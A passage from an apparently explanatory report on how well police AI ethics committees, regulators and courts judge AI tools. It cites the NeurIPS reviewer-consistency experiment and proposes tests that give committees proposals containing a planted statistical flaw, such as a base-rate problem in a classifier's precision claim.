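In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022), Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who chaired the committee, draws on its work to argue that independent ethical review has to operate alongside clear law and scientific standards. She and colleagues examined the committee again in a preliminary study in 2024. Research by people so close to a committee can explain how it reaches its advice, but the evidence would be more convincing if outsiders followed each project and recorded what the committee asked for, whether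 police made the change, and whether the problem it had predicted occurred.

### Whether anyone has tested the overseers

Regulators, ethics committees and the courts that authorise facial recognition also make judgements about AI, and researchers have hardly studied how good those judgements are. The Joint Research Centre consulted policymakers about oversight but did not test whether they could spot a faulty system. No known experiment has tested whether an ethics committee can find a hidden flaw in a proposed police tool.

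Approval rates can't show whether court oversight works. A court that grants 98 of 100 applications to search for trafficking victims may be approving almost anything, or police may apply only when the case is strong. Measuring an AI tool's influence by how often officers agree with it has the same problem.

Researchers could measure the consistency of police ethics committees fairly easily by having committees from two forces review the same proposals. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers. If police ethics committees often disagreed, a tool's approval would depend partly on which force proposed it. Agreement would be less informative, because both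 committees could miss the same flaw.

To test for that, researchers could give committees proposals that contain a flaw known to matter. One proposal might claim 99% precision for a classifier and mention only in an appendix that half of its test advertisements were risky. As with the job-advertisement classifier, precision would be much lower among ordinary advertisements, where risky ones are rarer. Committee members who asked about the base rate would find this problem, which an inspector could not see from a single flag. Researchers could also randomly assign some committees a statistician or a short checklist and find out whether either helped.
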